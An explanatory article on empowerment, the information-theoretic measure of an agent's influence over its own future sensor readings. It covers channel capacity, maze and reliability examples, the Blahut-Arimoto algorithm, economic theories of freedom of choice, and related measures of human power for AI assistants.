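# Empowerment as a measure of an agent's preparedness and influence

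## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent could change what it will later perceive. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot, or a simulated creature moving about a grid. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a single quantity that would rank situations for any organism or machine, without a new scoring rule for each task. They also proposed that an agent with more of this influence is better prepared for whatever it may later need to do, though the definition doesn't depend on that proposal.

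An earlier, simpler measure is the number of actions available to an agent. Players of the board game Othello call this number mobility, and on average they do better when it is high. In a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues gave two reasons why counting actions is not enough. Several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. In either case, the count overstates the agent's influence.

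To repair the count, we have to decide when two results are different. For example, a reader can turn a page with the left hand or the right. These actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the sight and feel of the moving hand matter too. Klyubin and colleagues treat two results as different if the agent can tell them apart with its own sensors. This rule excludes some real effects. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the firing, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Likewise, an agent with a hundred possible actions has no control if it perceives the same result after each of them.

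### The loop as a channel

At each time step in the model, the agent has a sensor reading, S, and takes an action, A. A third variable, R, represents everything else, including the agent's body and its surroundings. The reading depends on R, the action may depend on the reading, and the next state of R depends on its present state and on the action. An action can therefore affect a later sensor reading, but only through its effect on R.

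Klyubin and colleagues treated the route from an agent's actions to its sensor as a communication channel, a concept from information theory, which Shannon (1948) founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. In such a channel, a sender picks an input, a receiver observes an output, and a table gives the probability of each output for each input. In empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver. It picks a sequence of actions and reads its sensor after the last one. Its influence is how much the reading could reveal about which sequence it picked.

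Shannon's theory supplies the units. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the reading S, on average, once one knows the action A. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

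I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Mutual information depends on both the channel and how often the sender uses each input. A sender who always sends the same signal conveys no information, however good the channel is. Channel capacity removes the dependence on input frequencies by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs achieves.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading. For an agent in state r that looks n steps ahead (its horizon), the definition is:

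Eₙ(r) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S | r)

Here S is the reading after the nth action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The result is in bits. It is zero when the agent's actions make no difference to what it will sense, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of possible readings, whichever is smaller. The modeller chooses the horizon and the sensor, and changing either can change the result a good deal. This basic version is "open-loop", meaning that the agent chooses the whole sequence at the start and does not adjust it along the way, although later versions allow it to.

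Calculating empowerment for a particular state r can give a different result from averaging over states first. Consider a vehicle whose steering works normally half the time and in reverse the other half. A driver who knows which condition holds can choose left or right at will, and has 1 bit of empowerment in either condition. Averaging the two conditions before the calculation gives zero empowerment, because turning the wheel either way then sends the vehicle left half the time and right half the time. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, gives the general rule that information about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment and can raise it. The survey also distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which will be wrong if its model of the world is wrong.

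### What the agent could do

Empowerment is defined by what an agent could do and then perceive, not by what it actually does. Suppose two people spend an hour reading, one in a locked room and the other in an unlocked one. They do the same things, with the same effects, but the second has more empowerment over that hour because she could have walked out and would have noticed that she had.

Empowerment is the highest value the formula gives across all probability distributions over the action sequences. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution that attains this maximum is different from the one that governs the actions of an agent that seeks empowerment. Such an agent moves towards states from which it can reach many outcomes, but it need not go on to produce any of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026),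 which concerns people who share a setting with a robot, likewise uses the maximising distribution to score the state, not to predict what the person will do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the 2005 quantity "potential empowerment" to distinguish it from the influence that a particular set of skills exerts.

The measure also has to exclude correlations that do not come from the agent's influence. Someone who takes an umbrella on dark mornings will hear more thunder on the days they carry it. A record of all their days would show mutual information between the umbrella and the thunder, although the umbrella has no effect on the weather. The calculation of empowerment avoids this error by having an independent random source pick the actions, regardless of what the agent senses. Any correlation between an action and a later sensor reading must then come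 from the action's effect on the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. Observational data can replace such an intervention only under certain conditions. In particular, one must be able to rule out a common cause, such as the clouds in the umbrella example.

### Counting outcomes in a maze

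The formula is simpler in a deterministic world. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sensor reading, so H(S | A), the uncertainty about the reading once the sequence is known, is zero, and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely, as they are if the agent picks one sequence for each reading and gives those sequences equal probability. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach, so each extra bit means twice as many reachable readings.

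On an infinite open grid, this count has an exact formula. If the agent can step north, south, east or west or stay still, and its sensor gives its exact position, it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells after n steps. That is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. This value is the same wherever the agent starts, because the grid has no walls or edges.

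Klyubin and colleagues then put the agent in a 10-by-10 maze with walls between some cells. The agent keeps its five actions and its position sensor, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A horizon of five steps allows 5⁵, or 3,125, action sequences. Most are redundant; for example, two steps north, two steps back and a pause end in the same cell as five pauses. The cells' empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells. On open ground, the agent could reach 61 cells.

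Empowerment is high in maze cells where several passages meet and low in cells deep in a dead end. The program calculates these values from the effect of each move alone, without being given a description of junctions or dead ends.

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can distinguish, which may be fewer than the number it can cause. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states that, in a deterministic world, influence over observations equals influence over the world's final states only if the reachable states that matter all produce different observations. If the agent on the open grid could sense its column but not its row, its 61 reachable cells would give only 11 different readings, and its empowerment would fall from 5.93 bits to 3.46.

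### Where reliability enters

Capacity improves most clearly on a count of actions or outcomes when actions sometimes fail, as they do in most real settings. An agent with two actions, each of which always produces a different outcome, has 1 bit of empowerment. A second agent has four actions and four possible outcomes. Each action produces its own outcome 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the other three at random. The second agent has twice as many actions and possible outcomes but less empowerment, about 0.64 bits.

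Lecture notes from MIT on information theory show that when a channel treats all its inputs alike in this way, a sender does best by using them equally often. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so H(S) is 2 bits. Once the action is known, the outcome still has probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an uncertainty of 1.357 bits. The difference is 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states. On that reading, 0.64 bits is equivalent to about one and a half outcomes under full control. The same formula gives the values for other degrees of reliability:

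| Actions and their reliability | Empowerment (bits) | Effective number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, 100% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Four actions, 100% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Four actions, 90% | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| Four actions, 81% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Four actions, 70% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Four actions, 25% | 0 | 1.0 |

The four actions must each work about 81% of the time to provide as much empowerment as two that never fail. At 25%, every action leads to every outcome with equal probability, so the choice of action makes no difference.

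"Reliably" here means over long runs of repeated use, which is what capacity describes. The MIT notes explain this by counting the input sequences a sender can choose among, over many uses of a channel, if the receiver is to tell them apart. Capacity determines that number. For the four actions at 70%, a hundred repetitions would allow roughly 2⁶⁴ distinguishable messages, out of 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions. This does not imply that the agent can force any particular outcome on a single attempt, a limit on interpretation that *Goal Revelation* also notes.

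The distinction affects how the two agents rank. If someone requested one of the four outcomes at random, the agent with four unreliable actions would produce it 70% of the time. The agent with two perfect actions, if these produce two of the same four outcomes, would produce it half the time. Empowerment ranks the second agent higher because it measures how much information the outcome can carry about the agent's choice of action.

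### Why the best distribution, and not an even one

Giving every action the same probability and calculating the mutual information directly would be easier, but Jung and colleagues use a simple case to show why this fails in general. It does give the right answer for the four unreliable actions.

An agent has 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to one state, and the last leads to another. If the agent uses all 100 equally often, it reaches the second state only once in a hundred times. The outcome is therefore nearly certain before the action is known, and the mutual information between them is only about 0.06 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) However, the agent can choose between two states. Capacity accounts for this because the maximising distribution puts half the probability on the unusual action and divides the other half among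 the remaining 99. This gives a capacity of log 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

The problem with an even distribution over actions is that the result depends on how many of the actions are duplicates. If a panel has two buttons that do different things, adding 98 more that do the same thing as the first doesn't change what the person using it can bring about. But under an even distribution, the mutual information drops from 0.69 nats to about 0.056, while the capacity stays at 0.69.

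Over longer horizons, more action sequences lead to the same outcome. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the third state is a trap that the agent cannot leave. In the second state the two actions have different outcomes, so the effective number of outcomes is 2 at a horizon of one step. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, most of which end in the trap. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of outcomes from the second state falls to 1.75 at two steps, 1.45 at three, and 1.14 at five. With the maximising distribution it remains at 2 throughout. In the trap both methods give 1, meaning the agent has no influence.

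Jung and colleagues also point out that empowerment describes an agent's body and surroundings before anyone has specified how the agent decides, so there is no "normal" distribution of actions to use in the formula. Candidates include an even distribution and the maximising distribution, and only the second is unaffected by redundant actions. Its drawback is that an option counts in full even when only one of many action sequences would secure it, whether or not the agent would ever find that sequence.

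### Finding the maximum

In a deterministic world one can count the reachable readings and take the logarithm. With noise there is usually no such shortcut, and researchers use a procedure that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the table of probabilities that links each action sequence to each sensor reading. It then proceeds as follows:

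1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each sensor reading is under the current probabilities. Then give each sequence a score, d, for how far its own pattern of readings departs from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log [p(s | a) / p(s)].
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by the exponential of its score, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Sequences with distinctive effects gain probability, and sequences with commonplace effects lose it.
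4. Recalculate the scores, and take their average under the new probabilities as the estimate of the capacity. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate barely changes.

In the example of the 100 actions, the algorithm starts with even probabilities, so the common state has a chance of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. Each of the 99 equivalent actions scores log(1/0.99), about 0.01, while the unusual action scores log(100), about 4.6. The exponentials of these scores are 1.01 and 100. Multiplying each exponential by its action's probability, 0.01, gives the 99 actions a combined weight of 1 and the unusual action a weight of 1. Rescaling gives each side a probability of one half, so the algorithm reaches the maximum in a single pass. It does so in any deterministic world, because the first update always divides the probability equally among the reachable outcomes. Noisy channels generally need more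 passes.

The algorithm must give every sequence a starting probability above zero because, as Salge and colleagues note, multiplication can never raise a probability of zero. The greater difficulty is that the list of sequences grows quickly with the horizon. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps, but nearly 9.8 million over ten. In the version that Jung and colleagues developed for continuous states, which estimates the scores from random samples, the work in each pass grows with the square of the number of sequences. Doubling the horizon from five steps to ten would multiply that work by almost ten million.

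## The case for influence as preparedness

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even on a day when they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues use this example to introduce the idea behind empowerment. People choose the corkscrew because they generally prefer to be prepared, not because they have imagined every course their life might take with and without it and compared how long they survive or how many children they have. Salge and colleagues think the same preference explains why people would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned.

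Klyubin and colleagues made a similar argument in 2005. A bacterium that feeds on sugar lives longer and can reach more places to reproduce where sugar is concentrated. A chimpanzee of high rank has more choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can do more things. Othello players made a breakthrough in strategy when they discovered the value of mobility. Sugar, rank, money and mobility are each useful guides in one setting and meaningless in most others, but having more of any of them gives an agent more options. Klyubin and colleagues proposed measuring those options directly.

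The argument uses empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for prospective fitness, meaning how well an organism is likely to survive and reproduce. A proxy doesn't have to be right every time, but both of these depend on assumptions that can fail.

### Why they wanted a general measure

Evolution gives animals little feedback on how to behave. An animal that makes a fatal mistake can't learn from it, and Klyubin and colleagues doubted that a species with a small population could learn from deaths what to do in every situation. They suggested that organisms have an internal quantity that guides their behaviour during their lives. This would also speed up evolution, because small improvements in behaviour would bring small benefits.

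Pain already works like this. A burned animal moves away from the fire without working out that fire could kill it. Homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or sugar level within limits, is another example. But evolution had to select the right variables for each group of organisms separately. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that would not need this, and they gave it three properties:

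- **Local.** The agent can calculate it from the effects of its own actions on nearby states, without a long history or a map of the whole world. An animal rarely has anything more to go on.
- **Universal.** The same formula applies to any body in any surroundings. If a species gains a new limb or sense, its empowerment before and after is still comparable.
- **Independent of any task.** No goal or external reward enters the formula, although Salge and colleagues allow for minor parameters that depend on the agent's niche.

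Requiring the measure to be local creates a difficulty, because preparedness may depend on things far away. A local measure is informative about them only if distant parts of the world resemble nearby ones. They do in the 10-by-10 maze, where cells with high empowerment over ten steps tend to have short average distances to all the other cells. Salge and colleagues point out that a different world could change completely just beyond the agent's horizon, and they leave open when local empowerment reflects the wider world.

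### From influence to preparedness

Suppose food will appear in one of the maze's 100 cells, each equally likely, and the agent must reach it within five steps. From the cell with the highest empowerment, the agent can reach 46 cells, so it has a 46% chance of reaching the food. From the cell with the lowest, it can reach 11, so its chance is 11%. In this case, empowerment predicts preparedness very well.

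The example works because it assumes that the agent's goal will be an outcome its sensor can distinguish, that the goal will fall within the horizon, and that every outcome is equally likely to be the goal. If food always appeared in the same dead end, the agent would do better to wait there, even though its empowerment is low there. Ji and colleagues have proved a more general link between influence and later reward, but their result also depends on treating all states alike.

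Klyubin and colleagues give an example of influence with no obvious use. An animal lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its eyes detect. If evolution selected for empowerment, it would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they helped the animal do anything else. The flash gives the animal one more distinguishable outcome, and the formula does not consider whether that outcome is useful.

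### Kreps on the value of flexibility

The economist David Kreps had already studied why people value options they may never use. His 1979 paper, *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a set of options now and picks one from it later. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) illustrates the problem with a diner who must decide today which menu she will order from in several months.

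If a diner knows what she will want, a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best dish. A menu of steak and fish is then no better than whichever of the two she will prefer. So if she strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

Kreps started from a consistent ranking of menus and assumed two things about it. A menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it, and dishes that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after other dishes join it. He proved that anyone with such a ranking chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and gave each menu x the value:

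V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the dishes b in x

Here s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is how much she would enjoy dish b if she turned out to have that taste. For each taste, she takes the best dish on the menu, then adds up those values of U.

Kreps therefore derives uncertainty about future wants from the person's choices. The case for empowerment assumes this uncertainty, and also that every distinguishable outcome contributes equally to the agent's readiness. In Kreps's account, an option's value depends on the tastes that might make someone choose it. If the diner would not order liver under any taste she considers possible, adding it leaves the menu's value unchanged, whereas an outcome the agent would never want raises its empowerment as much as any other.

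The two accounts can still agree. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks states by the number of reachable outcomes, just as a diner might rank menus by length. Dekel and colleagues show that such a diner satisfies Kreps's conditions. She may expect to want exactly one dish, without knowing which, and to get nothing from the others. The example of food in the maze uses the same assumption.

However, other tastes would lead to the same ranking. Suppose there are three dishes, and she may turn out to prefer them in the order steak, fish, pasta; or fish, pasta, steak; or pasta, steak, fish. If her first choice is worth 3, her second 2 and her third 1, the formula gives 6 for any single dish, 8 for any pair and 9 for all three. She still prefers longer menus, but the third dish now adds less than the second. So we can't tell from a ranking by number of options which of several views of the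 future is correct. To narrow the possibilities, Dekel and colleagues also consider menus that contain lotteries over dishes.

They also drop the assumption that more options are never worse. Someone on a diet may prefer a menu without dessert, a long list may be hard to analyse, and giving up an option may bring a strategic advantage. Empowerment cannot represent such cases, because adding an action never lowers the channel capacity if the other actions keep their effects. The maximising distribution can assign the new action zero probability.

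### From preparedness to fitness

Readiness for many demands improves an organism's fitness if the future is varied enough to make it useful and if maintaining it does not use too many resources. Neither condition always holds. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies has succeeded in evolutionary terms, even though it no longer has influence over anything.

Eyes, muscles and brains also use energy, which the formula does not subtract. When Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors in a simulation, they had to add a small penalty for each point a sensor sampled, to favour economical designs. A real organism faces a similar trade-off, and for an animal in a stable niche, extra options may not be worth the energy they require.

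Survival is the most direct connection between influence and fitness. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that because a dead agent has no empowerment, more empowerment should on average mean a greater capacity to maintain homeostasis and avoid death. This does not follow from the definition alone, since a living agent with more empowerment than another may still be in greater danger. A driver on an open motorway can reach more places in an hour than one stuck in a traffic jam, but is also more likely to die in a crash.

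### The three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues organise the claims that motivated the research into three hypotheses. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. Rough approximations or habits could produce this behaviour without animals having to calculate channel capacities. To test this, Salge and colleagues suggest looking for cases where simulated agents that seek empowerment behave like animals in comparable situations. One could also check whether the states people prefer have high empowerment.

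The evolutionary hypothesis holds that adaptation changes organisms' bodies in ways that increase their empowerment. Processing information uses resources, so an organism wastes them on actions whose effects it can't perceive and on sensors that detect nothing relevant to its actions. For instance, fish that live in permanent darkness tend to lose their eyesight, while better hearing could still be useful to them. Researchers could test the hypothesis by evolving simulated organisms for some other objective and checking whether empowerment also rises.

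These two hypotheses are independent. Evolution might give a species a body with great influence over its surroundings without giving its members any tendency to seek more.

The AI hypothesis is that empowerment can motivate an artificial agent, without reference to any task, in a way that benefits a range of goals. A clear exception, according to Salge and colleagues, is when the people using the agent want it to reach a state of low empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there.

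In their 2013 survey they acknowledged that neither their own work nor other research had provided a conclusive argument for any of the three hypotheses. They added that the hypotheses might be too general to test by experiment until someone applies them to a particular scenario or task. Later experiments have tested parts of the AI hypothesis in this way.

### From a measure to a drive

Empowerment gives a number for each state, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. The simplest rule in Salge and colleagues' survey works as follows:

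1. For each available action, list the states it could lead to next, with their probabilities.
2. Calculate the empowerment of each of those states.
3. Average these values, weighted by the probabilities.
4. Take the action with the highest average, and repeat the process from the new state.

The agent picks the action a that maximises Σ p(s | a) Eₙ(s), where s is the next state and Eₙ(s) is its n-step empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this kind, gives a similar rule. The rule is "greedy" because it compares actions only by the next state they produce, although that state's empowerment covers the n steps after it.

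An agent that greedily maximizes empowerment can get stuck. Suppose it stands in a cell with 4 bits of empowerment, the next cell has 3 bits, and the one beyond has 5. If the agent can stay where it is, it will never cross the 3-bit cell to reach the 5-bit one.

A value function would avoid this problem. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted. An agent that always moves towards higher value therefore maximises its long-run reward. Empowerment lacks this property, as Salge and colleagues note, because it summarises what could happen from a state, not what the agent will accumulate by passing through it.

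One can build a value function from empowerment. Ji and colleagues define a policy, or rule of behaviour, that treats each state's empowerment as a reward and maximises the discounted sum. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, staying in the 4-bit cell forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. Crossing to the 5-bit cell and staying there is worth 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, so this agent crosses.

In some systems the greedy rule works anyway. Salge and colleagues used it to control a simulated pendulum, which swung up and came to rest upright. On the way, the pendulum passed through states with less empowerment than it had already reached, because a moving pendulum can't stay where it is. They say it is an open question which systems have this property.

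Averaging bits also makes the agent averse to risk in the number of outcomes it can reach. Suppose one action leads for certain to a state with 4 reachable outcomes, and another leads with equal probability to a state with 1 or a state with 9. The safe action has an expected empowerment of 2 bits and the gamble has half of log₂ 9, or about 1.58 bits, so the greedy agent chooses the safe action. But if only one outcome will matter, and each is equally likely to be that one, the agent should maximise the expected number of reachable outcomes, which is 5 for the gamble and 4 for the safe action. Maximising expected empowerment can therefore lead the agent to choose the wrong action even when empowerment ranks states perfectly by preparedness.

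### Having influence and exerting it

Many learning algorithms reward a related quantity, the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and their results. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "on-policy empowerment". It can't exceed empowerment proper. The agent earns the following reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′:

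reward = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

The agent's policy assigns probability π(a | s) to the action beforehand. A separate model, trained to infer which action was taken from the states before and after it, assigns probability q(a | s, s′) to the same action. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict in advance but is easy to identify from its result.

An agent is at a junction with four exits. If it picks an exit at random, each has a probability of one quarter, and the result reveals which one it took, so its reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it always takes the same exit or always stays at the junction, its reward is zero. The greedy rule, by contrast, could keep an agent at a well-connected junction indefinitely.

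Ji and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that seeks high empowerment takes the robot to the top, where it has the most routes available. Training on the mutual information of its behaviour produces a set of different routes down. A policy can take the agent to states with high empowerment and use more of that capacity there, but, as Belikov notes, it cannot raise the empowerment of a state.

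The case for preparedness concerns the influence an agent could have. A person who owns a corkscrew is ready to open a bottle whether or not she opens bottles at random. Rewarding actual influence may still help an agent learn the skills it needs to use its options.

### A tie-breaker or a sole objective

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues recommend seeking status, power, money and control as a "good rule of thumb" for someone who doesn't know what to do. The title limits this advice to cases where all else is equal. On this reading, empowerment settles choices that an agent's other aims leave open. For example, a driver with two equally quick routes home might take the one with more turnings in case a road is closed, but she still drives home. If empowerment were her only objective and home were at the end of a cul-de-sac, she would have no reason to go there.

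The preparedness argument supports using empowerment as a tie-breaker more strongly than using it as the sole objective. It explains why options are useful to an agent whose goals are still unknown. Once the agent has a goal, its other options matter only for what it may want later, and the argument gives no reason to think that this outweighs its current goal.

Klyubin and colleagues also propose empowerment as a utility function in its own right, and the simulated pendulum had no other objective. Such simulations can show how an agent behaves when it pursues only empowerment, but they provide little evidence about how well empowerment would break ties for an agent that already has a task.

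A strict tie-breaker would also rarely have any effect. If a delivery robot estimates its journey times to the second, two routes will seldom have exactly the same estimate. To give empowerment more influence, the designer has to decide how many seconds of delay to accept for an extra bit of empowerment. That number will differ between a robot that carries blood to an operating theatre and one that carries post, so the designer must again make the kind of task-specific choice that the measure was meant to avoid.

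## The objection that influence is not the power to reach goals

An agent is prepared if it can get what it may come to want. Empowerment gives an outcome the same weight whether or not the agent could ever want it, as with the animal that makes flashes in the dark. Economists ran into the same difficulty around 1990, when they tried to measure freedom of choice.

### Ranking menus by size

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, apart from what the chooser gets out of them. They made three assumptions, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates in roughly this form:

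1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, does not change which menu offers more freedom.

Only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies all three assumptions. The first assumption implies that steak alone offers as much freedom as fish alone. The third implies that the two menus remain equal after pasta is added to both. Repeating such steps shows that any two menus of the same length are equal. The second assumption implies that steak and fish together offer more freedom than steak alone. Adding pasta to both menus then shows that three options offer more freedom than two, and the same step works for menus of any length.

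Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle naive. Foster traced it to the first assumption by weakening the other two. He required only that a second option should not reduce freedom and that adding the same option to two menus should preserve their ranking. The rankings that remain all count options, either without limit or up to some cap. With a cap of one, all menus are equal. None of these rankings depends on how good the options are.

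Empowerment in a deterministic world also depends only on the number of reachable outcomes, so it ranks sets of outcomes exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's assumptions require. The first assumption corresponds to the fact that an agent with only one reachable outcome has zero bits of empowerment. A traveller locked in a train bound for home therefore has the same empowerment as one locked in a train bound for a prison camp.

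The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that the freedom a set of options offers depends on what the options are worth. Someone who must choose among three dreadful jobs is less free than someone who can choose among three good ones. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, Sen (1987) had already discussed freedom's intrinsic value separately from its usefulness. His term for what matters is capability, which Foster explains as the real freedom to achieve what people value and have reason to value.

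Counting options does seem to match how people use the word "freedom". Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, asked participants in several countries to rank sets of options, and a large majority ranked them by size when judging freedom. When the same people judged welfare, their rules varied widely. This suggests that a count can measure freedom as people ordinarily understand it without measuring how well off the options leave anyone, which is closer to what preparedness means.

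A count also ignores how similar the options are, so ten brands of bottled water score higher than a glass of water and a loaf of bread. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compared counting with other rankings, including one based on the range that the options cover.

One might try to repair the count by leaving out options that nobody would choose. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* shows why this is difficult if freedom is valuable in itself. The paper lists five conditions that each seem right and argues that they conflict. For example, reasonable people differ over apples and pears, so a menu of the two offers some valuable freedom. If we add a feast that every reasonable person prefers to both, the menu of three still offers some, because adding an option can't reduce freedom. But if we start with the feast alone, there is no choice and therefore no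 freedom. Adding the apple and then the pear can't increase the freedom, because every reasonable person prefers the feast, so the same menu of three offers no freedom.

The argument from preparedness avoids this conflict because it bases the value of options on what they let the agent obtain, so the feast alone is worth a great deal. But then a measure of preparedness has to refer to what the agent might want.

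### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does this. They designed it for AI systems that assist people, but the definitions apply to any agent with a list of possible goals. Each goal g is the set of states in which it counts as reached. For example, "the kitchen is clean" is the set of all states with a clean kitchen, wherever the kettle is.

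The capability C(s, g) is the discounted probability that the agent would reach g from state s if it pursued g. It is 1 if s already belongs to g, and 0 if the process ends in s with the goal unmet. Otherwise:

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is when the agent pursues g. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of goals that take longer to reach. If γ is 0.9, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81. If the agent has a 50% chance of doing so, the capability is 0.405. Heitzig and Potham give six conditions that capability should satisfy. More than one formula satisfies all six, so they chose the simplest.

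Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much the measure favours reliability. Suppose one person can be certain of reaching either of two goals, and another has a 50% chance of reaching any one of four. If ζ is 1, both have 1 bit. If ζ is 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham recommend, the first still has 1 bit but the second has 0, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. One of their conditions requires ζ to be greater than 1.

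This choice matters for the agent with four actions that each work 70% of the time. Its empowerment is lower than that of an agent with two perfect actions, although it is more likely to deliver an outcome requested at random from the four. With ζ at 1 and no discount for delay, the first agent has the higher individual power, at log₂ 2.8, or 1.49 bits, compared with 1 bit for the second. With ζ at 2, the first agent's score falls to 0.97 bits, below the second agent's, so individual power in its recommended form can also be higher for the agent that would satisfy fewer random requests.

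Individual power is still a count, since Heitzig and Potham describe it as a function of the effective number of goals a person can attain. They assume that it doesn't matter which goal has which capability, much as Pattanaik and Xu assumed that it doesn't matter which option is on a menu of one. Sen's objection therefore applies here too, unless the list of goals already reflects what people value. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so the list can't leave out dreadful states, but it can group many of them under a single goal.

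Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment for a single step where every outcome is a goal, provided that ζ is 1 and the person always takes the best action for her goal. Their proof doesn't extend to people who make mistakes, because only individual power takes mistakes into account.

A long menu shows the effect. Suppose each option on a screen leads to a different outcome, and a person is eleven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With ζ at 2 and no discount, the values are:

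| Options on the screen | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 2.32 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 55% | 3.32 | 1.60 |
| 40 | 22% | 5.32 | 0.95 |

Empowerment rises with every added option because it assumes the person can select any option at will. Individual power, by contrast, peaks at ten options and then falls.

### From reaching goals to having influence

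In *Goal Revelation*, a preprint dated November 2026, Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig connect the two measures through a third quantity, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their model, the person has one of N equally likely goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. The observer sees the whole sequence of states. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence, so it can't exceed log₂ N bits.

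Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The first inequality holds because success is informative. Suppose the observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal she reached first. If people usually reach their goals, this guess is usually right, and an observer who is usually right must have learned something. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum amount. When ζ is 1 and the average capability is p, the floor is:

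log₂ N − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

The first term is the observer's initial uncertainty about the goal. H(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term accounts for the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 goals is correct if the guess is wrong. The formula applies when p is at least 1/N, the success rate of a random guess. For smaller p, the lower bound is zero.

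The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey to them. Realised influence is the amount of information the actions convey to the states under the person's actual behaviour. Because people also react to what they see, the calculation uses "directed information", which at each step counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next state. Goal revelation and realised influence are equal if the person's goal and circumstances fully determine what she does. If she also acts at random, some of her influence is unrelated to her goal.

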